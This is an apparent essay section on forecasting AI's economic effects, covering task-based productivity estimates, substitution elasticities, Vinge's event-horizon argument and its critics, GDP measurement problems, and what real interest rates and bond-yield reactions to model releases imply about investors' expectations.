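Other economists have tried to forecast a single decade, where neither self-improvement nor the last few human tasks matter much. Daron Acemoglu's *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024) uses a rule known as Hulten's theorem: the gain in productivity is roughly the share of tasks affected multiplied by the average cost saving on each. His commentary *Don’t Believe the AI Hype*, reposted by nhac.vn, gives the numbers. AI would affect 4.6% of tasks and cut their cost by 14.4%, and

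0.046 × 0.144 = 0.0066

TFP would therefore be 0.66% higher after ten years, adding less than 0.1 percentage points to annual growth. MIT's *What do we know about the economics of AI?* reports his estimate that AI would raise GDP by 1.1–1.6% over the decade, including the effect of extra investment.

Aghion and Bunel (2024), in *AI and Growth*, apply the same rule but interpret the evidence on its inputs differently. Their estimate is 0.68 percentage points a year, according to *Forecasts of AI growth extended* (2025), about ten times Acemoglu's. An estimate close to theirs would follow if AI affected a quarter of tasks and saved 27% on each, since TFP would then be almost 7% higher after a decade. Aghion and Bunel also compare AI with past technological revolutions, which gives 0.8 to 1.3 points a year.

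Most later estimates are closer to theirs. In *Aggregate Productivity Gains from Artificial Intelligence*, Filippucci, Gal and Schief (2026) project gains for 65 American industries and get up to 0.9 points a year. *AI Economics* (2026) reports that Anthropic estimated 0.7 to 1.8 points from data on how people use Claude.

Acemoglu's inputs now look too low. His estimates of cost savings come from experiments in which early AI tools helped people write short documents or answer customers, whereas AI agents now complete some several-hour research tasks without help. However, *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) notes that most evidence on cost savings comes from tasks that are relatively easy for AI, so savings on harder work may be smaller.

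Adding even 1.8 percentage points to American growth of 2% would leave it below 4%. But none of these estimates can rule out an explosion in growth, because they are based on the tasks AI can do today and how much it saves on them. If AI learned to do many more tasks within the decade, growth would exceed the highest estimate. People can therefore largely agree about AI's present abilities and still disagree about growth in the 2030s.

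### What separates slow growth from an early explosion

Differences in the assumed elasticity between tasks explain some of the disagreement, but the speed of automation matters more. Jones and Tonetti use an elasticity of 0.3, and the Bayesian Investor blog cites 0.2 from a later version of their work. Other calibrated models of AI-driven growth use 0.5 to 0.67, according to Tadepalli. The table shows how fast the share of tasks that need people must shrink to allow steady growth of 30% a year, if the workforce is constant and machines are plentiful.

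| Elasticity between tasks | Human tasks that machines must take over each year |
|---|---|
| 0.2 | 19% |
| 0.3 | 17% |
| 0.5 | 12% |
| 0.67 | 8% |

At any of these elasticities, automation would have to be more than four times as fast as the 1.7% a year that Jones and Tonetti measure. Their two simulations support the same conclusion, since both use an elasticity of 0.3 and differ mainly in how fast machines improve.

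Davidson and colleagues' six-year singularity implies an elasticity of one, at which no task is essential. In Jones and Tonetti's model, automating a fixed 5% of the work outside software research would not produce a singularity, however good the software became. Erdil and Besiroglu, whose calculations are closer in structure to Jones and Tonetti's, allow tasks to be complements but assume that AI can do nearly all of them and takes over within years rather than generations.

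Researchers could measure several of these things. The estimate of the pace of automation is the easiest to improve. People who know each industry could check ChatGPT's judgements, and repeating the estimate every year would show whether the pace was rising from 1.7%. It has, if anything, slowed slightly since 2000. A rise to 4%, the computer industry's rate, would suggest the economy was moving from Jones and Tonetti's slow future towards their fast one. Data on the cost and reliability of robots in ordinary workplaces would directly test the forecast for 2030.

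The elasticity is harder to estimate, but income shares provide some evidence. The share of American business income paid to the owners of computers rose from about 3.7% to 4.3% in the late 1990s and has since fallen to 3.0%, even though computing became vastly more abundant. An elasticity below one predicts such a fall. Nordhaus's broader measure, which includes software, was still rising as a share of all capital, so the result here also depends on what is counted. If AI kept getting cheaper while its share of income kept growing, either substitution would be easier than Jones and Tonetti assume or AI would be spreading to new tasks. Distinguishing between these explanations would again require data on which tasks machines do.

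Nobody can yet measure how hard the last tasks will be to automate. Jones and Tonetti fit a curve to the tasks that machines have already taken over and extend it to the rest. Data up to 2023 are consistent with both a future in which people always keep 3% of tasks and one in which they keep none.

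## Can the economy be forecast after superhuman AI?

The strong event-horizon claim is that nobody today can predict anything about a world shaped by minds smarter than ours. Anyone who holds it has to reject both the simulations of slow growth and those of an early explosion, even though they describe very different economies.

### From unpredictable choices to an unpredictable world

The early premises of Vinge's argument are plausible. Human minds produced all past progress, and we can assume for the sake of argument that smarter minds will arrive. It is less certain that they will then determine what happens. The physicist Michael Nielsen, replying to Vinge in 1998, noted that very intelligent beings may lack the wish or the ability to dominate every part of human life. But AI could reshape the economy without governing anyone, by doing most of the research and production.

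Even if nobody can predict a smarter mind's choices, it does not follow that nobody can predict anything. Yudkowsky illustrates the first claim with Deep Blue, but in chess the result becomes easier to predict as the gap in skill grows, even though the weaker player understands less of what the stronger one is doing. On the Elo scale, a player rated 400 points above an opponent should score about 91% against them, and a player rated 800 points above should score about 99%.

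Spectators can make that forecast because they know that Deep Blue is trying to win and that the rules will not change. If they didn't know its goal, they could predict very little from its strength. Nobody knows the goals of a future superhuman AI with similar confidence. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who also replied to Vinge, suggested that people might predict its values because people will build it, although he allowed that its builders might make a serious mistake. He also expected economic reasoning to predict some of the behaviour of several competing AIs. The second suggestion is more robust, because competitors that waste resources tend to lose ground whatever they value, but it doesn't help if a single AI has no competitors.

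Vinge had compared people trying to understand posthumans with goldfish trying to understand people. Hanson rejected the comparison because goldfish cannot think abstractly at all, whereas people can reason about many kinds of mind, including minds far more capable than their own. He accepted that new kinds of mind would make the future somewhat harder to foresee, but he expected foresight to decline gradually rather than end at a particular point.

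This reply works better for economics than for chess. Knowing in general how a chess engine works is not enough to predict its next move, but economic forecasts seldom need that much detail. Hanson's own model of an economy run by machines requires assumptions about what the machines cost and how much work they do, but not about what they think.

### Limits that bind any mind

Nielsen counted the future as predictable to some degree if people can reasonably consider some outcomes more likely than others. By that standard, ruling out even a few futures refutes the strong claim that nothing about the future after superhuman AI can be predicted. In 1982, for example, physicists used only principles known since the 1920s to prove that no device can copy an unknown quantum state. If those principles are right, the limit also applies to a superhuman AI, so people can already rule out futures in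 which one makes such copies.

Energy sets a similar limit, though it is harder to express in GDP. An economy that grows by 30% a year and always needs the same energy per unit of output would need a thousand times today's energy after about 26 years. If a superhuman engineer raised the output from each unit of energy by 10% a year, the economy would take about 41 years to need that much energy. Limits set by scarce materials and essential human tasks are also hard to express in GDP, since a smarter mind might find substitutes for them.

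Conditional forecasts avoid some of these guesses. If the idea production function still holds and returns to research effort exceed one, AI research on fixed hardware accelerates. That function fits human research, and economists would have to measure the returns again once AI had replaced the human researchers. If every round of improvement takes at least a month, AI's ability cannot become infinite at a finite date. This second forecast is a theorem, so it holds however capable the researchers are.

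### What GDP would measure

Growth models cannot predict which goods a superhuman AI would invent. This is a problem even for forecasts of total output, because statisticians use prices to add different goods together. Suppose an economy produces computing and haircuts of equal value. Computing output then rises a thousandfold, its price relative to haircuts falls to a thousandth, and the number of haircuts stays the same. Total output has risen about 500-fold if measured at the old prices, but only about twofold if measured at the new ones.

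American statisticians take the geometric average of the two answers, which here is about 32-fold. They also compare each period with the one just before it, so relative prices usually change little from one to the next and the two answers are nearly the same. In an explosion, relative prices might change as much as in this example within a year or two. A new good makes the problem worse because it has no old price.

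GDP also depends on who has money to spend, since prices reflect what those people want to buy. Suppose consumer goods make up four fifths of output and new machines the rest. If production of machines grows by 50% a year, after five years GDP at the original prices is 2.3 times as high, even if consumption hasn't grown at all. If AI systems or a few wealthy owners did most of the buying, we could infer very little from rapid GDP growth about how other people lived.

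A forecast of 30% growth could therefore come true in several very different worlds. Forecasters could avoid some of this ambiguity by predicting physical quantities, such as energy use or how long a robot population takes to double.

### Infinity in an equation

Some growth models reach infinite output at a particular date, which can look like mathematical support for Vinge's horizon. Ord doubts that anyone working on these models believes the infinity will happen. He suggests treating it as physicists often treat a singularity, as a sign that the model must break down and that something it left out will take over.

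A small change to the equation shows why the infinity tells us so little about what anyone can predict. Suppose that technology follows dA/dt = kA², starts at 1 and reaches infinity after ten years. Now add a limit K of one million:

dA/dt = kA² (1 − A/K)

The two curves differ by less than 1% until A has grown a thousandfold. The first then goes to infinity, while the second levels off at one million at almost the same date. Anyone who knew about the limit could easily forecast the years afterwards. The infinity in the first equation comes from leaving out the limit, so it isn't evidence that the future is unknowable. Vinge's horizon also doesn't require a singularity, because a world could become incomprehensible while GDP grew at 2% a year.

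### Wide forecasts

Economics does support a weaker version of the event horizon. Near some thresholds, small differences in a model's assumptions turn fairly normal growth into an explosion. If cognitive work earns a third of GDP, making it free and unlimited would raise output by only half if the elasticity of substitution between cognitive work and other inputs is 0.5, but would multiply output by 38 if it is 0.9. Economists have not measured this elasticity for advanced AI well enough to choose between these cases.

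The uncertainty can also make averages useless. Roodman's model, which adds random shocks to his historical curve, gives future output an infinite expected value. He pointed out that giving this model even a little weight alongside a conventional forecast of stagnation makes the average infinite too. For example, if there is a 1% chance of infinite output by some date, the average over all outcomes is infinite even if output only doubles in the other 99% of cases.

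Replacing the infinity with a finite limit doesn't make the average much more useful. If the limit is 10,000 times today's output, the average in this example is about 100 times today's output. If the limit is a million times, the average is about 10,000 times. The average depends almost entirely on a limit that nobody knows, but the median outcome is a doubling in every case. Forecasters can therefore give useful medians and probabilities if they have some basis for the 1% probability.

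### Long-term interest rates as a forecast

Investors who buy 30-year bonds are already making decisions about the period in which superhuman AI might arrive. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, argue that real interest rates, meaning rates after inflation, should reveal what these investors expect. People who expect to be much richer later have less reason to save now and more reason to borrow, which pushes rates up. In the simplest model,

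real interest rate = ρ + g/θ

Here ρ is how impatient people are, g is the expected growth of consumption, and θ is how readily people shift consumption between years when interest rates change. If ρ is 1% and θ is 1, growth of 1% a year implies a real interest rate of 2%, and growth of 30% implies a rate of 31%.

Survey forecasts from many countries support the direction of this effect. In regressions by Chow and colleagues, real rates rose by about half a point on average for each extra percentage point of expected growth. At that ratio, a rise in expected growth from 2% to 30% would add about 15 points to real rates. But growth expectations explained at most a tenth of the changes in rates. The main sample also left out jumps in expected growth of more than half a point between surveys, so applying the ratio to a 28-point jump means extrapolating far beyond that range.

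Observed real interest rates are far below 31%. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023) put the 30-year real rate at 1.6% in May 2023 and used low rates as evidence against AI matching humans within 20 years. It also cited a one-year rate of 1.2%, but this is much weaker evidence because it mainly reflects the coming year. In the Mercatus Center interview *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026), Halperin said the 30-year rate was 2.75% by the end of March 2026, the highest in 20 to 25 years but within the historical range. In August the Chinese financial site 金融界 reported a rate above 3% in *AI基建债券“吸金黑洞”推升实际收益率* (2026).

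These figures rule out less than they seem to. Suppose investors think consumption growth might jump from 1% to 30% in 20 years and stay there until the bond matures. The simple model, with ρ at 1% and θ at one, gives the following rates.

| Probability of the jump | 30-year real interest rate |
|---|---|
| 0% | 2.0% |
| 10% | 2.3% |
| 25% | 2.9% |
| 50% | 4.1% |
| 90% | 8.3% |
| 100% | 11.7% |

The rate rises slowly at first because a bond's value comes mostly from the futures in which growth stays normal. In an explosion, people would be so rich that its fixed payment would be worth almost nothing to them. A 10% chance of explosive growth therefore makes the bond only about 10% less valuable, and spreading that loss over 30 years adds little to the annual interest rate. Low rates are good evidence that investors did not confidently expect explosive growth by the 2040s, but weak evidence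 that they ruled out a 10% or even 25% chance of it. Halperin also says that the test is for extreme growth in the near future, and that growth of 5% would be hard to detect.

The recent rise in long-term yields is also difficult to interpret. Robertson (2026), in *AI-driven surge in bond yields could be next risk for markets*, links it to heavy bond sales by AI companies and governments. Such sales can raise rates even if investors expect ordinary growth. According to 金融界, companies such as Alphabet, Amazon and Meta had sold nearly $220 billion of bonds by mid-August, twice the total for 2025. In October, strategists at the bank ING attributed about a fifth of the recent rise to AI, mostly through higher growth expectations (The News International, *AI is quietly driving US Treasury yields higher*, 2026). If a fifth of the rise since 2023, about 0.3 points, reflected a new belief in explosive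 growth, the probability of such growth would be about 10%, based on the table. But investors might only expect growth of 3% instead of 2%.

Higher interest rates could also reflect fear, since people who expect AI to kill everyone have little reason to save. *Pricing Transformative AI* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025) uses a model in which extinction and limitless abundance affect bond prices identically, because an extra dollar is worthless in either case.

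### What happens when new models appear

A more direct test is how bond yields move when investors learn something about AI. *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi 2025, revised July 2026) examines 30 dates on which leading AI companies released major models. Yields fell, by more than a tenth of a percentage point at some maturities, and stayed lower for about six weeks. They should have risen if good news about AI made investors expect explosive growth. The fall was concentrated around 17 releases that coincided with a shift toward earlier predicted dates for general AI on Metaculus, a crowd-forecasting site.

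In the simplest model, the average release lowered expected consumption growth by about 0.05 percentage points a year, or made an extreme outcome less likely. Either would be a strange response to good news about AI. The pattern may be partly chance, since the sample is small. The result for the three weeks on either side of a release holds after correcting for testing many maturities at once, but the result for six weeks does not. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025), however, reports that yields fell around releases that companies kept under their own control but rose around releases of models that anyone could download.

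Yields can also fall while expected growth rises. In a model by the economist Caleb Maresca, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), AI raises growth from 2% to 11% while the safe interest rate falls to nearly zero. This can happen if the gains go mainly to people who own shares, while the people whose saving sets the price of safe bonds expect to become poorer. Maresca's earlier paper, *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025), reached the opposite result with different assumptions. In that model, a household's wealth when AI arrives determines how much AI labour it controls, and one-year rates rise to between 10% and 16% before AI arrives. Inferring expected growth from bond yields therefore requires knowing who will own the AI.

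*U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI* starts from the same puzzle and proposes that faster growth would improve the government's finances and make its bonds safer. The other market data give this explanation little support. Andrews and Farboodi found no clear fall in the cost of insuring against an American default, and corporate bond yields fell too.

New goods also complicate the interest-rate test. If AI keeps inventing things that people badly want, an extra dollar might stay valuable even to someone already rich, so the prospect of growth would not discourage saving. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) similarly objects that economic growth "is not really one thing". A commenter on the forum post *AGI cannot be predicted from real interest rates* accepts that new goods weaken the test, but thinks most investors who expected an AI boom would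 still expect extra money to matter less to them afterwards. That seems right for someone expecting 30% annual growth, since new goods would have to arrive very fast to keep pace with incomes that double every two or three years.

Investors could be wrong even if we knew exactly what they believed. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish acknowledged this before their paper, in a forum post. They concluded in the post that low interest rates meant either transformative AI was probably decades away or markets were badly wrong.
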